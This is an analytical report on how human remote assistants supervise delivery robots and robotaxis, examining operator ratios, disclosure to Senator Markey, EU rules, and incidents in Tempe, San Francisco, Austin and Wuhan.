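BTW Media noted that Serve had published neither its rate of remote assistance nor its ratio of supervisors to active robots, figures that would show how much help its robots need. The company did announce in December 2026 that new navigation software had cut supervisor interventions by a third and made robots over 50 per cent faster in difficult, crowded places (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*). A third fewer interventions would normally let one person supervise about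 50 per cent more robots. But if the company counted interventions per kilometre, a robot that moves 50 per cent faster would need help about as often per hour as before.

Passers-by also help robots that get stuck. Rojas mentions a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot. The company doesn't pay for this help and probably doesn't count it in its intervention figures. Rojas also describes a video of a Serve robot in Los Angeles that repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. The company said that nobody was controlling the robot remotely, and that the system meant to make it give way had put it in the man's path instead. A robot that makes this kind of mistake may not request help, because its system treats the movement as giving way.

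### Where the 99.2 per cent comes from

Rojas's headline about Seoul combines a figure of 99.2 per cent with the claim that remote staff steer the robot through "every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel". The article cites The Korea Times for the figure. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026), the piece published there, contains nothing about staff steering robots over crossings. It reports an announcement on 2 December 2026 by Woowa Brothers, the company that runs the delivery service Baemin, so the primary source is the operator.

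Lee's own headline is also misleading, because it presents a share of the distance driven as a share of journeys. If 99.2 per cent of journeys needed no help, a person would step in on one journey in 125. But a person could step in on every journey, for 16 metres of each two-kilometre trip, and 99.2 per cent of the distance would still need no help.

Woowa Brothers also announced that one operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025. *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026), a Korean report on the same announcement, adds that the number had passed ten by April 2026. The robots have probably improved, since remote interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their original level, but the operator's job has also changed. Operators at first had to watch two or three robots on a screen the whole time, whereas the system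 now gives them a task only when a robot needs help.

The first ratio is therefore for continuous monitoring and the second for request-driven supervision, so the rise between them doesn't by itself measure how much the robots improved. Woowa Brothers' head of robotics told 전 (2026), in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*, that the robots were already driving about 99 per cent of the distance themselves in August, so that percentage can't have risen much further.

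The fleet is also small. About 20 robots work 14 hours a day and together drive a little over 7,000 kilometres a month. That averages 0.8 kilometres an hour per robot, so most of them must be standing still most of the time, presumably waiting for orders or customers. If they average 4 kilometres an hour when moving, only about four are moving at a typical moment. More will be out when orders peak, but an operator with 20 robots may still have far fewer than 20 to deal with. Because the company has only about 20 robots, it has had little chance to find out how one person would cope with 40.

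Ten years earlier, Fortune (2016) reported that Starship Technologies, another delivery robot company, expected one employee to eventually operate 100 robots at a time. If Woowa Brothers' figure is typical, the industry is still well short of that.

### Eight metres in every kilometre

The remaining 0.8 per cent of the distance is 8 metres per kilometre, about the width of a two-lane road. Starship Technologies (2026) counted about 200 million road crossings in 22 million kilometres, or nine per kilometre. If robots in Seoul cross roads about as often, a person could drive the robot across one road in nine and the company's figure would still be 99.2 per cent.

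Distance is a poor measure of difficulty because the hard parts of a journey are short. A kerb, a crossing or a gap between a parked scooter and a wall takes up a few metres of a journey that is otherwise plain pavement. Some of the hardest decisions are made while the robot is standing still. A robot that waits at the kerb until a person tells it the road is clear, and then drives across by itself, might add nothing to the share of the distance driven by people.

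The same percentage can therefore mean very different amounts of work. The examples below use the Seoul fleet's 7,000 kilometres a month and assume each call takes 20 seconds.

| Help in each kilometre | Calls per hour, whole fleet | Share of one operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| One crossing of 8 metres | 17 | 9% |
| Four manoeuvres of 2 metres | 67 | 37% |
| One crossing of 8 metres and five decisions at the kerb | 100 | 56% |

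All three fleets would report 99.2 per cent. To tell them apart, we would need the number of calls per kilometre and how long each one takes. Woowa Brothers' figure of one-eighth as many interventions per delivery is closer to what we need, but Lee's article doesn't define an intervention or include the original rate, which matters because a fleet that started at 40 interventions per delivery would still need five.

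None of these measures identifies cases in which a robot kept driving when it should have requested help. The distance it drove would count as autonomous and so raise the percentage.

### What EU law will require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) includes rules for supervising autonomous mobile machines. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January). Manufacturers must meet its requirements for new machines, so warehouses can keep using robots they bought earlier.

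The regulation defines a *supervisory function* as remote monitoring that is "non-permanent", so it doesn't require anyone to watch all the time. Where such a function is relevant to a machine, it has to meet several conditions:

- The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
- The function must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that call for intervention.
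- The supervisor may use it only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and state.
- These commands may work only when the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or by camera, and its protective devices are operational.
- If the function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

In daily warehouse work, the fourth condition may matter most. Under it, a supervisor who sees only a red icon on a dashboard could not restart a stopped robot from a desk. The supervisor would need a camera view of the aisle, or someone would have to go and look. This should prevent some accidents, but it would also make interventions longer.

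The requirement for alerts is the hardest to meet because it amounts to request-driven supervision, in which the machine or its sensors must recognise a situation that the designers did not foresee. The best detector in Rao and colleagues' comparison caught 69 per cent of failures on average, and the researchers had chosen which failures to test. The regulation also sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor and no maximum response time, so a company could meet these conditions with one person supervising 20 robots or 200.

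## What robotaxi companies disclose about remote assistance

US federal law doesn't set a maximum number of robotaxis per supervisor either. Until 2026, the companies had published little about the people who help their cars. On 3 February that year, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions to Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and to May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which run or develop driverless cars. All seven replied. Some went through his questions one by one, as *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) does, while others sent two or three pages of general description. Markey published the letters on 31 March with his own findings, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

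### How a request works at Waymo

Waymo described its arrangement in the most detail. According to its letter, a request goes through these steps:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently carry on alone.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent from a shared pool who has the right certification for that kind of task.
3. The car stays in control and keeps working on the problem. It solves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.
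4. If the car still needs advice, the agent looks at the scene and responds. Some tasks are as simple as checking whether the car is clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle.
5. The car checks the advice against current conditions, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
6. The agent goes back to the pool and takes the next request, from any car.

In a video that Waymo cites, a car put off following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into it.

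Waymo stresses that its agents do not continuously monitor a car or group of cars. Its supervision is entirely request-driven, so a mistake that the car doesn't recognise may bring no help. Tesla's staff also answer calls from passengers, who might notice such a mistake. But an empty car has no passenger to call, and *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles with nobody inside.

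A senior group of Waymo agents, the Event Response Team, handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. Its members can also prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles an hour, with the wheels at a fixed angle, to get it out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder. This comes close to remote driving, which Waymo says it does not do. As of February, nobody had used this capability outside training.

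### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had a fleet of about 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time, or about 43 cars per agent. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines.

The number of cars driving at any one time is lower. Waymo's fleet covers more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, including stops at traffic lights, about 1,200 are driving at a typical moment, or 17 per agent. Only the Event Response Team can deal with a collision, and Waymo did not say how many of the 70 agents belong to it.

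It is also almost impossible to tell from the ratio how often people help. Suppose an average request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time. Waymo averages about 10 miles of driving per trip. If all 70 agents were always busy, they would handle 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 3 miles driven, which is three or four on a typical trip. If they were busy a tenth of the time, they would handle one for every 28 miles, or about one every three trips.

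Waymo's fleet has been growing, so the February figures may be out of date. According to Hubbard, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, compared with just over 400,000 across all six of its cities in February. Waymo says its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves, so the number of agents may not have grown as fast as the fleet. Waymo also wrote that some American and Chinese competitors use remote driving, so their ratios would not be comparable with Waymo's.

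### Shifts, breaks and delays

The table combines the companies' letters with figures that Markey's staff obtained in later correspondence. Network latency is for one direction only.

| Company | Shifts and breaks | Measures against distraction | Network latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, by day or night, three or four days a week; lunch and other breaks | Limits on personal devices and irrelevant conversation | Not given |
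| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, including 80 minutes of breaks | Phones out of reach; no general web browsing | Usually 100–140 milliseconds; worst case 500 |
| Motional | Not given | Not given | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | Not given | Mentioned without details | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch | Software that detects inattention | Not given |
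| Waymo | Typically 9 hours; agents can log out when tired | No personal devices on the operations floor | Median of 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Regular breaks and lunch; no lengths given | Supervisors watch performance in real time | Worst case 333 milliseconds |

Aurora's shifts are the longest. It disclosed neither its ratio of staff to trucks nor its rate of requests, so outsiders can't tell whether its specialists are mostly idle or mostly overloaded. Aurora trains specialists to manage fatigue, lets them take time off for it and tells them to leave their workstations during breaks. May Mobility is stricter about rest and requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

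Zoox has the clearest safeguard against overload. It monitors how busy its staff are across all its centres in real time, and when they are too busy it can call in more people, transfer work to another centre or offer fewer cars to passengers. Cutting the number of cars reduces the number of requests, but it probably works better for a busy Friday evening than for a sudden burst, because cars already carrying passengers can't be taken off the road immediately. Zoox did not say how busy its staff have to be before it acts.

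Tesla is the only one of the seven that described remote driving as part of its service. It wrote in its letter that staff may take direct control as a last resort, and only when the car is stationary or nearly so. They can then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour if its software grants access. Tesla wants to be able to move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it. At 10 miles an hour, a car travels about 45 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so network latency matters more for Tesla than for the others. Tesla did not disclose its latency, but said its software checks the quality of the connection before accepting commands.

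For the other companies, network latency is a small part of the delay. Waymo says the average time from a car's request to an agent's answer, including the network and the agent's work, is "a matter of seconds". A round trip to an agent in the Philippines takes about a fifth of a second longer than one to an agent in Michigan, which would be 2 per cent of a ten-second response.

### What the companies withheld

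No company disclosed how often its staff help, which was one of Markey's main questions. May Mobility argued that companies don't count interventions in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. This is partly true, because Waymo's cars send requests even when they could proceed alone, and would look worse in a simple count than cars that send them only when stuck. A company could also improve its figure by setting its cars to request help less readily. These problems justify publishing separate counts for different kinds of request rather than withholding the numbers.

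Motional came closest to answering. It wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 per cent now. These shares don't show how the total number of requests changed. The total could have fallen by 89 per cent if other requests stayed equally common, or stayed the same if other requests became more than nine times as common.

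None of the letters gives a full distribution of response times. "A matter of seconds" is an average, so a few waits could still last several minutes. Waymo measures its agents' handling time, and Motional measures how long its agents take to connect and to resolve a request, so at least these two companies already have much of the data.

Markey also asked about any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none, Zoox referred him to its public crash reports, and Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential. Waymo also declined to share its ratio of operators to vehicles, though in the same letter it gave the number of agents on duty and the size of its fleet, which are enough to calculate an average. It may have been protecting the ratios it uses for planning, which would reveal more than that average.

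### Markey's criticisms

Markey's report argues that frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. It also criticises Waymo for using staff abroad, who have Philippine, not American, driving licences. The report points out that each company sets its own limits on network latency. But Markey (2026) told the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

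His criticism of latency is the weakest. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has identified a dangerous level for remote assistance. His point about licences is more plausible, at least for requests that depend on knowing American road rules. Waymo says it trains its overseas staff in those rules and retrains all agents every six months. It could answer the criticism better by publishing each centre's error rates on the same kinds of request.

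### Late answers

The companies say safety doesn't depend on remote staff responding quickly, because the vehicle does the driving and can stop by itself. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe, for example by pulling off the motorway, if a remote specialist fails to respond for any reason. Waymo says its vehicles' requests for assistance aren't meant to help avoid collisions, and Zoox says its staff don't have to respond in real time to prevent one.

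Markey's report objects that a car which pulls over when it loses contact must be relying on people. It relies on them to finish the trip, but it doesn't necessarily need them to avoid a crash. His stronger objection is that the companies assume a car can always reach a minimal risk condition without help. Sometimes a car causes a problem by where it stops. According to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*, NHTSA wrote to developers in July 2026 about driverless vehicles that had, among other things, blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters.

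Tesla's remote driving and Waymo's tool for moving a car at 2 miles an hour both exist because a car may stop somewhere it shouldn't stay. Slow help can be dangerous in those cases, and many cars may need help at once, as in the San Francisco blackout.

To test their reply, the companies would have to publish how long cars wait for answers, including the slowest cases, and whether they wait in a parking space or a live traffic lane. They could also compare what happened after fast and slow answers. Hard cases probably take longer and are more dangerous, so a fair comparison would use requests of the same kind, some answered immediately and others delayed only because all the agents were busy. If the delayed requests led to no more collisions, hard braking or blocked roads, the companies' case would be much stronger.

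### Wrong answers

All seven companies also say their vehicles would not act on unsafe advice. Waymo tests this with every software release. The outside firm TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it follows the industry's best-practice guide. But the audit covered training and procedures, and Waymo's letter doesn't include a rate of wrong answers.

A car can reject advice only if it can tell that the advice is unsafe. This is easiest when its sensors can detect a physical danger, such as the cyclist in Waymo's video. When the car requests help because its software can't interpret a situation, it may have no independent way to check the reply. In Austin, for example, a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

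Judging how well the check works would require three numbers: how many answers are wrong, what share of those the car rejects, and what share of correct answers it rejects. Suppose agents give 10,000 answers a day and 1 per cent are wrong. If the car rejects 95 per cent of the wrong ones, it still acts on five a day. The third number matters because a car could avoid all bad advice by rejecting every answer, but then its agents couldn't help it. Real records may contain too few dangerous errors for a reliable estimate, so companies could also test the software in simulation with deliberately wrong answers. Waymo may do something like this in its release tests, but its letter gives no results.

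Even complete answers to Markey's 14 questions would not have shown how often a car made a mistake without requesting remote assistance.

### Proposals since the letters

Lawmakers have paid a lot of attention to where remote staff work. When Markey wrote to the companies, Florida was the only state that required them to be in the United States. In May 2026, a House of Representatives committee approved a transport bill that would require the same for driverless trucks, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks is working its way through* reports that the Transportation Secretary could set further requirements for remote assistants. Bot Auto, a Texan truck company, promised in August to keep all its remote assistants in the country, arguing that police and firefighters need to reach them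 without delay or miscommunication. That is a more convincing reason than a tenth of a second of network latency, although a good call centre abroad might also meet this need.

Markey announced in March that he was working on a bill of his own, which would set standards for remote assistants' location, qualifications and network latency, and require companies to report data (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). His earlier bill, the AV Safety Data Act, could be more useful for testing the companies' claims about late answers. Introduced in January, it would make them report unplanned stoppages and miles driven (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Stoppages per mile would show how often cars get stuck, but not how long they wait for help.

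NHTSA is also updating its 2017 guidance on automated driving. It plans to release drafts topic by topic and take comments for at least a year, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment of Automated Driving*. The law firm Covington (2026) reported in June that the agency's staff expected to seek comments on remote assistance in the coming months.

Washington, DC, is considering more direct limits. A revised bill from November would let a city agency restrict remote operators' hours and set ratios of operators to vehicles, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). A fixed ratio would be simple to enforce, but it would apply equally to cars that need help every hour and cars that need it every week. To set a sensible ratio, the agency would need the intervention rates that all seven companies declined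 to give Markey.

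## What incident investigations show

Investigators can obtain records that companies would not otherwise publish, and can sometimes determine where a supervisor was looking in the seconds before an accident. How much they find out varies greatly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that looks for the causes of accidents without assigning blame, spent 20 months investigating a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. The evidence about a blackout that stranded robotaxis in San Francisco comes mostly from a city hearing and the company's own statements. The evidence about a mass breakdown in Wuhan comes from a police briefing and press reports.

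### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The Uber employee in the driver's seat had only one car to supervise. Her job was to monitor it continuously, with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video from a camera facing her.

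| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 miles an hour | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve, 74 metres from the point of impact | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
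| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Hits the woman at 39 miles an hour | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software detected the woman early enough but could not predict her path. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement each time. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

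Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to wait a second before any emergency braking. The car did not alert the operator when that second began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the car would not brake hard just to make it less severe. The design relied on the operator to notice the danger unaided.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. This estimate of the available time looks cautious. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover in the same time at constant speed. At the braking rate police calculated for the site, the car would have stopped in about 21 metres, which it covers in 1.1 seconds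 at 44 miles an hour. An operator could therefore have started braking about a second later than the NTSB's figures imply and still stopped in time. The operator in this crash still looked up too late, because she also needed time to react.

Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the same operator that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, close to the average in experiments with automated cars. That would have been fast enough if the system had alerted her when it first detected the woman. It gave no alert then because it did not predict that the woman would enter the car's path.

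### Complacency and oversight

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident, on the same stretch of road one lap before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

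The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. Her experience with the car makes complacency plausible. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. If the car made a mistake this serious once in 50,000 trips, someone who completed 73 of them had about a 1 in 700 chance of encountering it.

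The vigilance decrement is a poor explanation, however. The show started at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during a long watch. The NTSB also ruled out fatigue. More rest breaks would probably not have prevented this crash, but checking what she was doing might have.

Uber could have checked, because the camera recorded every trip, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video, and she had received an award for her performance in late 2017. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, about once every eight seconds, so a supervisor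 who watched almost any minute of that video would have noticed.

Uber had also removed two other safeguards. One was the second crew member. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The second person had mainly recorded unusual events on a laptop, and Uber reasoned that a new tablet made this simple enough for the driver to do. The NTSB pointed out that a second person could also have spotted the hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road.

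The other missing safeguard was Volvo's emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. These results are optimistic because the simulations assumed perfect sensors. But in closed-course tests by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

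The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. For robot fleets, keeping the emergency braking on is probably the most useful precedent, since a second person in every vehicle would defeat the purpose of a fleet.

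### The San Francisco blackout

The Tempe car did not request help in time, whereas in San Francisco too many cars requested it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and some cars stood in the road while they waited for a response.

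| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2025 | The lights go out, a backlog of requests forms and Waymo eventually pauses its service |
| 21 December | The disruption continues after lasting overnight |
| 23 December | Waymo publishes its explanation |
| 9 January 2026 | California's Public Utilities Commission questions the company |
| 2 March | City supervisors (San Francisco's elected legislators) hold a hearing |
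| 1 July | Deadline for a state rule on answering first responders' calls |

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for first responders. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. In Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a company representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which cars obstructed first responders.

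### Counting stops and cars

Waymo's robotaxis almost certainly made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes during San Francisco's December power outage. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports this figure, which city officials took from Waymo's data. KQED and SFCTA both wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo had only 800 to 1,000 cars in the city, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Even if every car got stuck, the average was 1.6 to 2 long stops per car.

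The sources nearly agree on how many cars people had to move in person. Waymo reported 62 retrievals by its roadside staff or tow trucks to KQED, and two cases in which first responders moved a car. SFCTA counted at least 63 retrievals, including at least two by first responders. The difference may come from how each source counts the cars that first responders moved.

There was about one retrieval for every 25 long stops, so most of the cars apparently moved again without a visit. These figures do not show how soon they moved, because a count of stops lasting "at least two minutes" does not distinguish a three-minute stop from an hour-long one. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

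### Why the backlog grew

A shortage of agents may be only part of the explanation. If all 7,000 crossings had led to a request and each request had taken an agent 30 seconds, the total would have been about 58 hours of work. That is 50 minutes each for the 70 or so agents Waymo had on duty at a typical moment two months later. These agents also had to help cars in other cities, but they could still have handled the work over several hours if it had arrived evenly. The requests must have come in bursts, taken much longer than 30 seconds or reached the agents in an inefficient order. There may also have been fewer agents on duty that day.

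The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that companies' systems for sorting and assigning requests might be inadequate, which could make delays grow beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If ten cars are waiting in line at a junction, only the first can go. Answering the other nine first would take four and a half minutes of agents' time, at 30 seconds each, without moving any of the cars. By the time those nine reached the junction, the answers might be out of date and the cars would have to send new requests.

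Waymo has since set up a triage system for operational problems, according to SFCTA. This fits Smith's suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a company might add such a system after any overload. Smith also considered whether the wireless network had failed or the cars had rejected the agents' advice. Waymo's account of a backlog makes a complete network failure unlikely, but it doesn't show how often cars rejected advice.

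Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed Waymo's management rather than the cars' software. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and argued that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the trouble began (Fortune, 2025). An earlier pause would have prevented new trips, but cars already on the road would still have had to cross dark junctions to return to their depots, unless they could park nearby.

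Waymo acknowledged that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to its current scale. The requests work well for a small fleet but become a liability when hundreds of cars send them at once. The company can now send information about a regional outage to the whole fleet, so that cars at dark signals don't need to request confirmation. This should work better than hiring more agents because it prevents the burst of requests.

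The change also removes a human check at some of the junctions where the cars were least certain. How much risk this adds depends on how often agents had told cars to wait. If agents almost always confirmed the car's plan, the check mainly caused delay.

Waymo told the hearing that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative could not say how many people it had added. He would not commit to a request from the fire and emergency departments to feed their "avoid the area" notices directly into Waymo's software. Such a connection could keep cars away from an emergency without anyone calling the company.

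### Thirty seconds to answer a call

AB 1777, a 2024 California law, gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes, more than a hundred times that limit.

The rule requires a response within 30 seconds but sets no deadline for solving the problem. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department, told the hearing that remote operators are sometimes unable to move a car even when firefighters get through to them. If an operator answers in ten seconds, the company has met the limit, even if an ambulance then waits 40 minutes for a tow truck to move the car. The limit also applies to calls from first responders but not to the cars' own requests for help, which caused the backlog.

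A second limit, on how long a car may block a road after the first call, would be closer to what firefighters need but harder to enforce fairly, because a tow truck can get stuck in the same traffic.

### The disruption of 4 July

Three days after the deadline, Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco's streets again. More than 100,000 people had come for the holiday, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). After fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens of robotaxis got stuck in the Presidio, a large park next to the bridge.

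The cause seems to have been different from that of the blackout. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Waymo also told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed. Remote agents can give a car guidance, but they couldn't recharge the cars that ran out of battery in the traffic and needed towing. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo confirmed these cases but did not say how many there were.

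Communications may also have been a problem, because many people in the area reported losing phone service. Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection can't get help. He added that Waymo has only a few dozen assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. These are an outside expert's comments, not findings. Waymo's records would show few requests arriving from the stranded cars if the network had failed, or a backlog like the one in December if there were too few assistants.

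San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, raised another possible failure in a letter to California's transportation secretary. He wrote that the manual overrides meant for public safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed. If so, the backup failed when remote help was least likely to be available.

How much of the traffic jam was Waymo's fault is unclear. Uber, a competitor, blamed it for obstructing a few key roads. But Uber's own data showed that the congestion affected human drivers too, with two-thirds of its drivers in the Presidio moving at 10 miles an hour or less at 9 p.m. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars only one part of a "stew of bad things". Stalled cars cause congestion and congestion drains batteries, so each problem would have made the other worse.

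In a letter described in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), Lurie complained of cars immobilised in travel lanes and shuttle buses trapped behind them. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that the cars sometimes travel in a long line, and that the rest become "paperweights" if the first cannot determine how to proceed.

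Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation. Such a standard would make it harder for companies to claim that late responses to requests for help are harmless.

Lurie asked the state to require working overrides and proof that fleets can handle large-scale incidents. On 28 July, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to prevent robotaxis from blocking first responders or backing up traffic at intersections (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). A readiness test would have to cover more than power cuts, because Waymo's update for dark signals would have done little for a car with a flat battery.

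### A wrong answer in Austin

A prompt answer from a remote agent can also make things worse. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026:

1. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
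3. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. A fourth vehicle passed the bus.
6. The agent answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers. There was no crash.

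The NTSB released these findings on 3 March. They were still preliminary in September and did not include a probable cause, so the reason for the agent's mistake remains unknown. Even in daylight and clear weather, the agent may have had a poor view of the bus or answered too quickly. Four vehicles had already driven past, which could have made it look as if the signals were off. The agent was in Michigan, so the case does not support the concern that staff abroad are more likely to misunderstand American roads.

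The car had already correctly stopped. Without an answer, it would probably have stayed stopped for longer, perhaps until the bus left. A slower answer might therefore have been safer, so this case complicates the use of speed as a measure of remote assistance.

A car could guard against such mistakes by combining the agent's answer with its own estimate. Suppose its software puts the chance that the signals are active at 70 per cent, and agents answer this kind of question wrongly 2 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

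$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{No}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.02}{0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.98} \approx 4.5\%$$

or about 1 in 22. Waiting for the bus to leave costs a minute or so, while passing it could kill a child, so the car should stay put. A second "No" from another agent would reduce the chance to about 0.1 per cent if the two made their mistakes independently. They might not, because both could be looking at the same unclear picture.

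Waymo knew before the Austin incident that its cars had a problem with school buses. NHTSA had opened an evaluation in October 2025, and on 10 December, about a month before the incident, Waymo had announced a recall of 3,067 cars to update their software. Better software can help a car recognise a bus, but it won't prevent this kind of error if the car still accepts an agent's wrong answer.

The Austin school district has reported several similar incidents, including one two days later, and the NTSB is investigating them together. It would help to know how many involved an agent. If the cars usually passed buses without requesting help from an agent, the main problem is their software, but if agents often answered wrongly, Waymo needs to change how it trains them, its displays or the weight its cars give to the answers.

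### The breakdown in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff went to the scene. In a briefing early the next morning, police reported no injuries and attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure.

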